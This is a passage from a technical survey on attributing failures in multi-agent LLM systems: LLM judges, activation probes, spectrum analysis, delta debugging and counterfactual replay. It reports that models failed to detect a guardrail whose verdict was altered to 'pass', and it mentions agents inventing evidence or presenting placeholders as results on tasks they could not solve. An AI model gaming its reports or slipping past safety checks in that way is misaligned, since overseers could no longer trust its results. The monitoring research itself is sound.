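Some failures start in the software around the agents, for example when a tool becomes slow or a message goes to the wrong agent. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could diagnose such faults from telemetry, the data that monitoring tools collect. They used five applications with three to five agents each: a database assistant, a book writer, a social media manager, a web page generator and a recruitment assistant. They ran each application on five inputs and injected ten types of fault one at a time, which gave 250 faulty traces, and added 25 fault-free ones. They compared each faulty trace with a clean run on the same input to confirm that the fault had left a signal. The signal was often masked when the fault was a delayed message between agents.

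The best of five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the affected component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both right in 22%. The other four models had at most 14 billion parameters, so a wider choice of large models would probably do better.

Scores varied greatly with the fault. Every model included an explicit tool error among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. No model included a bypassed guardrail, a safety check whose verdict the researchers had changed to "pass", in more than one of 25. Such a trace looks normal unless the reader knows that the request should have been blocked. Supplying a clean run for comparison did not help with this fault, but it raised one model's detection of oversized tool responses by 55 percentage points. The models also often missed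 faults that ordinary code could find, such as a tool call repeated at least three times with the same input. They listed this loop among their top three guesses in only 2 to 12 of 25 cases, even though the trace summary gave the number of repeats. The researchers left rule-based detectors for future work.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires logging for high-risk systems. These include systems that evaluate job applicants, so a commercial version of the recruitment assistant would probably qualify. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and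 for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain all three articles. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

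Logs that meet these requirements might not be enough to attribute a failure. Article 12 states the purposes of logging but specifies which fields logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require each agent's full input, the provenance of its information or a snapshot for replay. A provider could plausibly argue that a log of times, outcomes and errors was adequate, though technical standards still in preparation may require more. The requirements also cover only logs "under their control", so the airline and the hotel chain would each have only half of the record.

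### The costs of recording more

Full inputs take up far more space than the conversation, because each model call usually repeats the earlier text. Suppose a run has 30 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and each call receives all the earlier text. The conversation is 30,000 tokens long, but the inputs total 435,000. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages each call received, avoids most of the duplication.

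Reading long traces is expensive. In the data from Zhang, Li and colleagues, the median trace had about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000. Running DeepSeek-v4-pro on all 275 raw traces cost $16.45, compared with $1.91 for summaries with one line per span. Its first guess was right slightly less often on the raw traces than on the summaries.

Full traces are also a privacy risk because prompts and tool results can contain personal data or trade secrets, so OpenTelemetry attaches warnings to the message fields. Chen and colleagues avoided real users, ran web tasks in a browser with no personal history, and filtered and inspected the traces before release. A company recording its customers' requests has fewer options, and deleting all the content would prevent failure attribution. When Zhu and Pu redacted the content of the TraceElephant traces, all five models scored zero both on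 identifying the responsible agent and on identifying the step where the failure occurred.

When a model is hosted, a developer can save every request sent to the provider, but not the provider's hardware state or any unannounced change to the model. OpenTelemetry has a field for a random seed, but describes the seed as making the same result only "more likely". When Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated their diagnoses with the hosted DeepSeek-v4-pro at temperature zero, its first answer changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

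## Finding the decisive step by reading the log

The simplest way to automate attribution is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask it which step caused the failure. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested judges on their Who&When benchmark in 2025, and most later work on reading logs uses the failed runs in that benchmark.

### Three ways to question a judge

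The 184 failed runs in Who&When come from 127 systems. CaptainAgent supplied 126 of the runs, each from a different team, and none of these has more than ten steps. The other 58 runs come from a single system, Magentic-One, and have between 5 and 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets that involve web browsing and general reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures:

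- All at once: the judge receives the question and the whole log, and names an agent and a step in a single answer.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log one step at a time and decides whether the newest step is a mistake. The first "yes" ends the search, and that step becomes the answer.
- Binary search: the judge reads the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half, and the process repeats until one step remains.

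One wrong decision can make the second and third procedures pick the wrong step. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If 20 sound steps come before the mistake, the step-by-step search has a 64% chance of stopping too early. A binary search through 64 steps takes six decisions. If the judge makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it gets all six right in only 26% of searches.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, once with the correct answer to the task and once without. The table shows the average of the two conditions.

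| Procedure | Agent accuracy, CaptainAgent | Agent accuracy, Magentic-One | Step accuracy, CaptainAgent | Step accuracy, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guessing | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

The all-at-once procedure was best at naming the agent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the judge having seen what every agent did. It was worst at naming the step, perhaps because models have trouble finding one item in a long text. The paper's abstract reports 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy for the best method, but the first figure comes from the all-at-once procedure and the second from the step-by-step procedure.

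Supplying the correct answer raised the step-by-step procedure's step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs from 15% to 26%. On the Magentic-One runs, it barely changed step accuracy under any procedure.

Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. In runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures had a step accuracy near zero. This is partly because longer logs have more steps to choose from, and a random guess among 100 steps is right only 1% of the time. Many wrong answers were close to the labeled step. Across the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once answer fell within five steps of the label 43% of the time.

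A hybrid method raised step accuracy on these longer runs to 12%, from 8% for the step-by-step procedure alone. The judge first read the whole log to name the agent at fault, then examined only that agent's steps one by one. But the hybrid used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for a single reading of the whole log.

The judges' answers were more useful taken together than individually. All three procedures identified Magentic-One's web surfer as the agent at fault more often than any other agent, and so did the experts who labelled the runs. A developer with time to improve only one agent would therefore have chosen the same one using either the judges' answers or the experts' labels. However, this comparison covers only one system, and a judge that selected the web surfer by default would also have matched the experts' most frequent choice.

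### How well current models do

Newer models are much better at finding the step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the 126 CaptainAgent runs with the all-at-once procedure. It cut each step's text at 1,500 characters, which shortened about a quarter of the steps. GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45.2% of runs (95% interval 36.5% to 54.0%). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.1%, GPT-5.4 41.3% and DeepSeek-R1 40.5%, but the sample is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is better than these three. The weakest model, Nova Micro, scored 12.7%.

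Random guessing scored 11.9% in this test, well below the 19% that Zhang and colleagues give for the same 126 runs. Compared with 11.9% rather than 19%, GPT-4o's 13% in the all-at-once procedure was roughly at chance instead of below it.

Even newer models have scored little better. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra several times each, and both scored between 45% and 50%. Each model scored 47.6% once, which has an interval of 38.9% to 56.3%. In two runs with identical scores, Claude Opus 5 chose different steps for 9 of the 126 failures. These models still miss the labelled step about half the time, although some misses may be defensible because the labels record what three experts agreed on after discussion.

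The models do better when they can name several candidate steps. The labelled step was among the top three choices of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 76% to 79% of runs. But the runs have at most ten steps, which makes this easier, and a rule that ranks steps by position alone gets the labelled step into its top three 52% of the time.

The procedure also matters less for strong models than it did for GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 scored 45% all at once, 40% step by step and 42% by binary search, and these differences could be due to chance. The procedure still matters for some models. Qwen3-32B scored 35% all at once but 13% by binary search, although Zhao and colleagues also gave it less text per step there.

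*CatchBench* leaves out the longer Magentic-One runs, but *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) reports results for both parts of Who&When. It tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had step accuracies of 43% to 52% on CaptainAgent runs and 25% to 39% on Magentic-One runs. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. Even so, the lowest Magentic-One score is nearly three times the best that Zhang and colleagues obtained from their three basic procedures.

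### Adding structure and checks

Some methods try to improve a judge by reorganising the log or checking the first answer. ECHO (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) presents the log at several levels of detail and combines the verdicts of several analyses. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented ECHO from its published description and tested it with six models. Their version's step accuracy averaged 32% on the CaptainAgent runs and 17% on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 28% and 13% for the step-by-step procedure with the same models.

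RAFFLES instead checks answers repeatedly, alternating between a judge that proposes a step and an evaluator that assesses the proposal. ErrorProbe similarly pairs an analyser with a verifier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ErrorProbe with GPT-4o and without the correct answers. ErrorProbe found the labelled step in 39% of CaptainAgent runs and 22% of Magentic-One runs, compared with 22% and 14% for the best of the three basic procedures. On runs of the same two systems from the TraceElephant benchmark, ErrorProbe found the step in 27% and 28%, compared with 16% and 13%.

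A log lists steps in order, but a step may depend on a message from 20 steps earlier. Several methods therefore turn the log into a graph of dependencies. GraphTracer trains a model to follow the flow of information back to the source of an error. CHIEF prompts a model to build the graph, so the result depends heavily on that model. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, CHIEF found the labelled step in 15% of Magentic-One runs with GPT-4o. With a model of 8 billion parameters, it found the step in only 2% of runs, while the same model found it in 9% by going through the log step by step.

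DCFA, the method Wang and colleagues propose, combines a graph with imagined corrections. A model first lists suspicious steps. It then links one step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to choose a provisional answer.

The second stage tests that answer and its neighbours in the graph. A model writes a corrected version of the whole log. For each step i, the method joins the corrected steps 1 to i to the original remainder, and a model predicts how the run would end. S(i) measures how close the predicted outcome is in meaning to the correct answer, and the contribution of step i is the improvement it adds:

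ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The search starts at the provisional answer and moves backwards and forwards along the graph as long as it finds steps with a positive contribution. A model then chooses the decisive step from the steps the search collected.

DCFA averaged 45% on the CaptainAgent runs, 13 percentage points above ECHO, and 21% on the Magentic-One runs, 4 points above ECHO. Most of the gain on the CaptainAgent runs came from the graph. The imagined corrections added about 2 points on the CaptainAgent runs and 3 on the Magentic-One runs, and increased the time per run from 32 seconds to 300.

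The method needs the correct answer to the task, which a developer may not have. It also executes nothing, so its corrections are only as good as the model's predictions. If DCFA corrected the first two steps of the ferry run, the rest of the log would still contain the script's old result of 11. The model would have to predict that the script would have returned 14 for the right file.

The size of DCFA's advantage is also uncertain, because baseline scores vary widely between papers. Wang and colleagues report a step accuracy of 17% for DeepSeek-R1 with the all-at-once procedure on the CaptainAgent runs, while Zhao and colleagues report 41%. Zhao and colleagues adapted the procedure and shortened long steps, which may explain part of the difference. DCFA reached 53% with DeepSeek-R1, which is 36 points better than the first baseline but only 13 better than the second.

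### Using the judge's activations

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. These can contain information missing from the model's written answer. Several methods extract activations from a model with openly available weights, which need not be the model that ran the agents.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, learn only from successful runs, which developers can collect without labelling any steps. Their method, OAT, averages the activations for each step and compresses them to 64 numbers, so that a run becomes a path through a 64-dimensional space. A small neural network learns to reconstruct the paths of successful runs. In a failed run, the anomaly score of step t is the squared distance between its actual position h(t) and the reconstructed one ĥ(t):

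e(t) = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖²

Yeh and colleagues trained the network on four fifths of 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool-using agents. They tested it on 88 failed runs in which annotators had marked every step that contributed to the failure. OAT's F1 score was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was a weak baseline, since naming one step at random scored 0.26. Two older anomaly detectors, which assess each step separately, scored 0.41, so most of OAT's lead over GPT-5 did not require modelling the path.

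They then applied the same network to Who&When, aligning the new activations with the old ones without using any labels. OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the labelled one in 45% of runs. OAT's main advantage is speed. It scores a run in a few milliseconds, or about a second if the activations are not already available, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 took between 4 and 40 seconds.

The most abnormal step in a failed run is often not the one that caused the failure. In some cases where OAT missed the root cause, it flagged the point where the failure became explicit. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this problem downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents' later attempts to recover also went wrong. A method that scores steps separately can easily pick one of those attempts instead of the click.

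Their method, SOAP, tries to trace such signals back to their source. It starts from a collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in the activations largely describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of these patterns and gives a high score S(i) to any step that fits them poorly. It then uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each step draws on earlier text, to adjust the scores:

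adjusted score(i) = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, with more weight on those that draw heavily on step i, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. In one TraceElephant run, the unadjusted score was highest at the end, where the orchestrator repeated a wrong answer. The adjustment moved the prediction back four steps, to an agent that had misread a program and proposed the wrong fix.

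Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with other methods on half of the Who&When runs. All the methods below used the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and none received the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Step accuracy, CaptainAgent | Step accuracy, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17% | 11% |
| Step by step | 11% | 16% |
| CHIEF | 29% | 3% |
| ErrorProbe | 40% | 22% |
| OAT | 17% | 10% |
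| SOAP | 48% | 34% |

With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP did about as well on the CaptainAgent runs as the strongest judges in *CatchBench*. But it needs some labels, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose its settings, including the band of patterns. On the CaptainAgent runs, the unadjusted score was right 39% of the time with the chosen band, but only 12% with all the patterns. The adjustment added 8 points on those runs and only 1 on the Magentic-One runs.

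*ReCast* uses labels throughout its training. It reports that the raw activations of the decisive step closely resemble those of other steps in the same run, so it trains an additional network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to tell the decisive step apart from the others. *ReCast* outperformed the strongest competing method by 5.7 points on the CaptainAgent runs and 9.2 points on the Magentic-One runs. AgenTracer, another trained reader, learns partly from faults that researchers injected into runs.

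*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* investigates whether a model's activations contain the right answer when its written reply is wrong. The study used seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each layer of a model, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish steps labelled as failing from all others. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at each step. On a new run, it predicts that the step with the highest sum is the failing one.

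The probes were right in 37% to 48% of CaptainAgent runs, depending on the model, while the best prompt for each model was right in 11% to 24%. On Magentic-One runs, the ranges were 18% to 29% for the probes and 4% to 18% for the prompts.

The researchers then tried to carry this information into the model's written answer, a technique they call grafting. Models contain attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of a text. The researchers picked out one group of heads that tended to focus on the labelled step in the training runs, and another group that strongly affected which step number the model wrote. On a new run, the method chooses a step by a vote across the first group, then adjusts the second group to favour that step. Grafting had higher step accuracy than the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs. Its accuracy ranged from 22% to 38% on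 the CaptainAgent runs and from 11% to 29% on the Magentic-One runs.

The study calls the difference between probes and prompts a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the experiment does not quite establish that the models know the answer. The probes learned from labelled examples that the prompted models did not have. They could have learned features that merely correlate with the labels, such as an early position in the run, and the study reports no control for position. The results show that the activations can be used to predict the labels, but it is less clear whether the models had identified the cause of the failure.

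### Whether a log can show a cause

All these methods can be criticized because a log records only what happened, while whether a step caused the failure depends on what would have happened if that step had been different. Suppose two versions of the ferry system produce identical logs. In the first, the coding agent's script works on any of the operator's files. In the second, the script would have failed on the 2024 file because the operator had renamed a column. If the later agents behave as they normally would, correcting the download would make the first run succeed but not the second. A method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both.

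This objection applies especially to methods that learn from examples. OAT gives a high score to any departure from successful behaviour, including harmless ones, and a probe can use anything that distinguishes labelled steps from the rest. Better scores on Who&When would not answer the objection, because the experts also read logs and did not rerun the systems. A judge that agrees with them may share their mistakes about what caused the failure. Yeh and colleagues dropped the counterfactual test from their definition of an error partly because annotators can neither obtain an ideal replacement action nor regenerate the run from that point.

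An estimate from a log can still be good. Someone who sees that a script simply counts the rows above 500 has good reason to think it would have given the right count for the right file. Reading a log also takes much less work than intervening, which requires extra executions and an environment that the developer can restore at every step. A developer can't do that with a live customer conversation, for example, and Yeh and colleagues consider these requirements impractical in most settings.

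A team could also use interventions on a small sample to check how far to trust a reading method. If correcting the step a judge named rescued 70 of 100 sampled runs, while correcting a random step rescued 20, the team would have grounds for using the judge on thousands of similar failures. A method can also fail such a check. When Shen and colleagues had models mark first mistakes, these rarely coincided with the largest drop in the chance of success, although the models had not been asked to find that drop.

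Reading the log can also reduce the number of interventions a developer needs. In the short CaptainAgent runs, the labelled step is among the best judges' top three candidates more than three quarters of the time. These runs average nearly nine steps, so a developer could test those three candidates instead of every step.

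## Finding the decisive step by comparing many runs

Other runs of the same task can sometimes provide a comparison that a single log lacks. If a developer runs the ferry task ten times, the web agent may fetch the right file in some runs and the wrong one in others. Software engineers made such comparisons long before there were agents. Spectrum-based fault localization identifies elements that appear more often in failing runs than in passing ones. Delta debugging tests parts of a failing case to find a small part that still fails.

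### Scoring elements by suspicion

In ordinary software, the elements are usually lines or functions of a program, and the "spectrum" records which of them each test executed. For agents, an element can be an action, such as downloading a certain file. A formula then turns the counts for each element into a suspicion score. One common formula is Ochiai:

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing runs that contain the element, p is the number of passing runs that contain it, and F is the total number of failing runs.

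Suppose the ferry system fails in six of ten runs. The web agent downloads the 2023 file in all six failures and in one passing run, where the checking agent notices the wrong year and the team starts again with the right file. In three of the failures, the checking agent approves the count without opening the file. The table also gives scores from two other standard formulas.

| Element | Failing runs (of 6) | Passing runs (of 4) | Ochiai | Tarantula | Kulczynski2 |
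|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent downloads the 2023 file | 6 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Orchestrator requests the March 2024 counts | 6 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Checking agent approves without opening the file | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Ochiai correctly ranks the wrong download highest of the three elements, even though one run recovered from it. But it ranks the orchestrator's request above the skipped check. The request occurs in every run, so it cannot explain why some runs fail and others pass. Tarantula compares an element's rate in failing runs with its rate in passing runs, so it ranks the request last. But it ranks the skipped check first, which occurred in only half of the failures. With so few runs, the skipped check's association with failure might also be a coincidence. An unrelated element that appears in three of the ten runs has a one in six chance of appearing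 only in failures.

The consequences of a mistake can score as high as the mistake itself, or higher. The script returns 11 in the same seven runs where the web agent downloads the wrong file, so both score 0.93. The final answer of 11 appears in all six failures and no passing run, so it scores 1.00. A developer can discard the final answer as an obvious symptom, but intermediate symptoms are harder to recognise.

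The passing run with the wrong download is an example of coincidental correctness, in which a run executes the fault and still succeeds. Without that run, the download would also score 1.00. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) reports that handling such cases improved Ochiai's overall result on a set of ordinary programs by 17%.

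### FAMAS

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies spectrum analysis to multi-agent systems with a method called FAMAS. Its main example is a Magentic-One run that had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. At step 3 the system searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results, and it repeated the mistake at step 21. A judge blamed step 11, where the log contained the words "file not found". The researchers then ran the task four more times. The two runs that failed included the bad search, while the successful runs used a better one.

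FAMAS has four stages:

1. The system runs the failed task 20 more times, which gives 21 logs including the original.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each log in chunks and converts the entries into triples of agent, action and resulting state. One triple from the ferry run would be "web agent, downloads passenger counts, has the 2023 file".
3. The triples are sorted by agent, and the model then groups those that describe the same action and state in different words.
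4. A formula scores the triples in the original run, and the highest-scoring triple is the answer.

The formula multiplies a suspicion score by three weights:

S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K is the Kulczynski2 score, the average of two shares: the share of failing runs that contain the triple, and the share of runs containing the triple that fail. FAMAS discounts repetition here, so that a run in which the triple occurs n times counts as only 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of a run. β is the triple's share of everything the agent did across all the runs. γ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the triple. These two weights stop busy agents from dominating the ranking. The last weight, α, raises the score of an action that occurs n times in the original failed run:

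α = 1 + log(n) / log(1/0.9)

In the ten ferry runs, the web agent acts 11 times, and 7 of those actions are the wrong download. The download scores 0.93 × (1 + 7/11) × (1 + 7/10) = 2.58. The score for the final answer of 11 drops to 1.90 because the orchestrator takes many other actions. But the script's result of 11 still ties with the download for first place, which Ge and colleagues count as a miss.

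Repetition has a very large effect on an action's score. An action that occurs twice in the failed run has an α of 7.6, while β and γ together can multiply a score by at most 4. This weighting suits the fish-bag run, where the repeated search was the mistake, but is less suitable when agents repeat a sound action because an earlier mistake keeps making it fail.

On the 184 failures in Who&When, FAMAS identified the labelled agent 58% of the time and the labelled step 29% of the time. The best GPT-4o procedure found the step 20% of the time. The advantage came from the Magentic-One runs, where FAMAS found the step 41% of the time and GPT-4o at most 9%. On the CaptainAgent runs, FAMAS scored 24%, slightly below GPT-4o's best score of 26%. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater length of the Magentic-One runs, which provides more data for the statistics. Newer judges are roughly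 twice as accurate as FAMAS on the CaptainAgent runs, but on the Magentic-One runs FAMAS still scores slightly higher than the best of them, though that judge's score comes from a small sample.

The comparison with judges probably makes FAMAS look better than it is, because a judge has to name one step number, while FAMAS names a triple, which can cover several steps. In the fish-bag run, a single triple could cover both step 3 and step 21.

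The full formula found 54 of the 184 labelled actions, compared with 39 for Kulczynski2 alone, so the weights account for a good part of the result. Removing β or γ reduced the number to 51, and removing the adjustments for repetition reduced it to 43. Using fewer reruns lowered accuracy slightly, to 46 actions on average with five reruns and 51 with fifteen.

FAMAS is slow, taking an average of 38 minutes for a CaptainAgent failure and 248 minutes for a Magentic-One failure. Of those 248 minutes, rerunning the system took 136 and converting logs into triples took 103. More than a year later, the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) still used FAMAS as its example of attribution from repeated runs.

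### Shrinking a failing input

Delta debugging starts from one failing case and removes parts of it. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser that followed 95 recorded user actions on a page of 896 lines. Their program reduced the actions to three and the page to one line. This took 139 automated tests and 35 minutes.

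Each test has one of three outcomes: the failure appears, the program works, or the result is unresolved, for example because the shortened input is invalid. The algorithm, called ddmin, splits the input in half and tests each half. Whenever a shortened input still fails, ddmin continues the search from that input. If neither half fails, ddmin divides the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then the input without that piece. The search ends when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear.

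Zeller and Hildebrandt illustrate this with an input of eight elements that fails only when elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. No half or quarter of the input fails alone. But the input still fails without elements 3 and 4, so ddmin drops them. It then drops 5 and 6, and finally 2. The search takes 19 different tests. For n elements, the number of tests ranges from about 2 log₂ n, when one element causes the failure by itself, to n² + 3n in the worst case.

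The elements that remain are all needed for the failure, but they need not be mistakes. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) gives the example of an eight-line program that prints a wrong number. The minimal version keeps the line that prints the number, but also a harmless line without which the program would not compile. Shrinking a failed agent run in this way would probably keep the user's question too.

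A shortened input can also fail for a different reason from the original. In one test, Zeller and Hildebrandt fed 1,000 random characters to a program that formats text. ddmin reduced the input to 2 characters when any crash counted as the failure, but only to 60 when the crash had to occur at the same place in the program as the original crash.

### Finding when the difference arises

A minimal input does not show where the execution went wrong. *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) extended delta debugging to find that point by comparing a failing run with a passing one.

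Their example is a small program that sorts numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints 7, 8, 9. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The program passes its sorting function a list length that is one too large, so the function also sorts the next number in memory. In the passing run that number is 1961, which stays at the end and doesn't affect the output. In the failing run it is 0, which moves to the front, so the 14 is no longer printed.

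The method pauses both runs at the same point, copies some of the failing run's values into the passing run, and lets the passing run continue. If the failure now appears, the copied values include a cause, and delta debugging narrows them down. At the start of the program, the cause is the number of inputs. Once the sorting function has been called, it is the stray 0. A search through the steps in between finds where the cause changes from one to the other, which Cleve and Zeller call a cause transition. In this example, the transition occurs at the call that passes the wrong length. Both runs execute that call, so comparing which lines they executed would not reveal it.

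A developer could look for the same kind of transition in the ferry system. Swapping the conversation after step 1 between a passing and a failing run would make no difference if the orchestrator's requests were the same, but swapping the downloaded file after step 2 would change the outcome. The method needs corresponding states in both runs, though, and by step 5 one run may have called an agent that the other never used. Cleve and Zeller ran into this problem with a crash of the GNU C compiler. Only the failing run executed the faulty code, so the method had no matching state in the passing run to compare and stopped at a nearby line.

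### Delta debugging on prompts and traces

Little published work applies delta debugging to failed agent runs. Most uses so far shorten prompts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt for as long as the model still gave matching answers. Across six models, they removed 65% of the characters on average. They repeated each successful test and treated unstable answers as unresolved. *SkillReducer* (2026) similarly looks for the fewest clauses in an agent skill's description that still lead the system to select that skill correctly.

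In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to diagnosing a failure by searching for the smallest phrase that makes a model refuse a harmless request. In "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", that phrase was "kill", and the model answered when they changed it to "terminate". They warn that a prompt can contain several such triggers, and that the model may refuse a shortened prompt for a different reason.

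The closest application of delta debugging to agent traces deals with successful runs. Coding agents often leave abandoned attempts in their final code. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines when only three changes were necessary. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) uses the trace to group edits made between tests, then tries removing whole groups before single edits. This cut unnecessary changes by 18% to 33%, with about half as much testing as ordinary delta debugging.

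After removing an edit, TRIM only has to rerun the tests. Removing a message from a failed agent run is harder to evaluate, because the agents have to regenerate everything after it, and the outcome can change by chance. As in a judge's binary search, one wrong verdict can lead the search to the wrong step. Repeating each trial would reduce this risk but multiply the number of runs.

### Whether the premises hold

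Spectrum-based methods need the mistake to recur. Ge and colleagues observed that it often does, and *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) offers some indirect support, since two types of failure accounted for 83% of one system's failures and 95% of another's. But the same type of failure can come from different mistakes. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which tried to reproduce 536 failures, notes that a new run may fail in the same broad category but for a different specific reason. In the ferry example, a mistake that occurred only in the original run would have an Ochiai score of 0.41, well below the score of the harmless opening request.

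Whether a mistake recurs also depends on how the model groups the triples. If it puts all web searches together, good and bad searches become the same element. If it separates them by wording, almost every search is unique.

Spectrum analysis also needs some runs that pass. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 reruns. Some tasks are beyond current systems. Li and colleagues found that none of five models solved any task in 65 of 340 categories, although those models date from 2025. Without a passing run, Ochiai ranks elements only by how common they are among the failures, and Tarantula is undefined. When Ge and colleagues used Tarantula in FAMAS, it found only 2% of the labelled actions. They attribute this mainly to a lack of successful runs. If that is right, FAMAS often had no successes to compare with, and some of its correct answers came from frequency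 and repetition alone. Spectrum analysis, like redrawing a step, misses mistakes that the system makes in every run.

The scores also treat each run as independent evidence. If a website is down for an hour, all the runs in that hour may fail and all may include a visit to an archive. Ten such runs provide little more evidence about the archive than one. A run that saves a wrong figure to shared memory can also make the next run fail. Using different models does not necessarily solve this. On tasks that none of the models could solve, Li and colleagues found that the models behaved in very similar ways, inventing evidence, presenting placeholders as results or stopping early. Those actions would look suspicious in a spectrum, but the models may have done these things only because they were already stuck.

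Even with enough independent runs, an association between a step and failure may not be causal. Rerunning the same task rules out differences in task difficulty, but one early choice can still lead to both a fatal step and a harmless one. If the archive holds only the 2023 file and the web agent always takes a screenshot there, the screenshot will be associated with failure, but skipping it would not prevent the failure.

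Older evidence from ordinary software suggests that testing a suspected cause is worth the extra work. Cleve and Zeller used 129 small programs, each with one planted defect. Earlier researchers had found that pooling the lines executed by failing runs gave no useful results on these programs. Comparing a failing run with the most similar passing run did better, letting a programmer ignore at least 90% of the code in 17% of cases. Cause transitions, which depend on changing the program's state, achieved this in 26% of cases, though they pointed to the exact defect in only 5%.

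## Finding the decisive step by changing it and running on

Comparing many runs shows which step to suspect. To test whether that step caused the failure, a developer can restart the run just before it, change the step and see how the run ends. Researchers call this counterfactual replay.

### How a replay works

In the ferry run, the suspect is step 2, where the web agent downloaded the 2023 file. A replay has four stages:

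1. The developer restores the prefix by returning the system to its state after step 1, with the same conversations, files and settings.
2. The developer makes one intervention. Here, the web agent downloads the 2024 file instead.
3. The run continues. The coding agent, the checking agent and the orchestrator all act again, and may act differently from before.
4. The developer repeats this from the same point and compares the outcomes.

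The developer has to run the continuation several times because it is partly random. Suppose 17 of 20 continuations end in the right answer, 14. If the true rate is 85%, a single continuation would have had a 15% chance of failing, and the developer would have wrongly concluded that step 2 was not decisive. Even with 20 continuations, the 95% interval is wide, from 64% to 95%. The developer also needs to compare this rate with the rate for continuations that leave step 2 unchanged, since some failed runs recover without any change.

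A system can restore a prefix by loading a checkpoint, if it saved one after each step, or by repeating the recorded actions in a clean environment. *VERSE* (2026), which improves the software around coding agents, starts each replay in a fresh copy of the task's environment. The agent continues on its own after the last recorded action that *VERSE* keeps, and the task's own tests grade the final code.

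Replay can also show that there is no decisive step. *Before the Fall* (2026) compared the chance of failure after a given prefix of a run with the chance from the start. It used small models on calendar, refund, email and inventory tasks. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a prefix that made failure more likely than it was at the start. In 5 others, the agent was already likely to fail before its first step, which suggests that the task was too hard for it. The remaining 7 were unstable.

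### What can be changed

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, offers five interventions, and each tests a different explanation of the failure.

| Change | Example from the ferry run | What a rescue would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The web agent chooses again at step 2, with the same model and input | The wrong download was partly bad luck |
| Force an action | The web agent downloads the 2024 file | The choice of file caused the failure, even if the agent always chooses wrongly |
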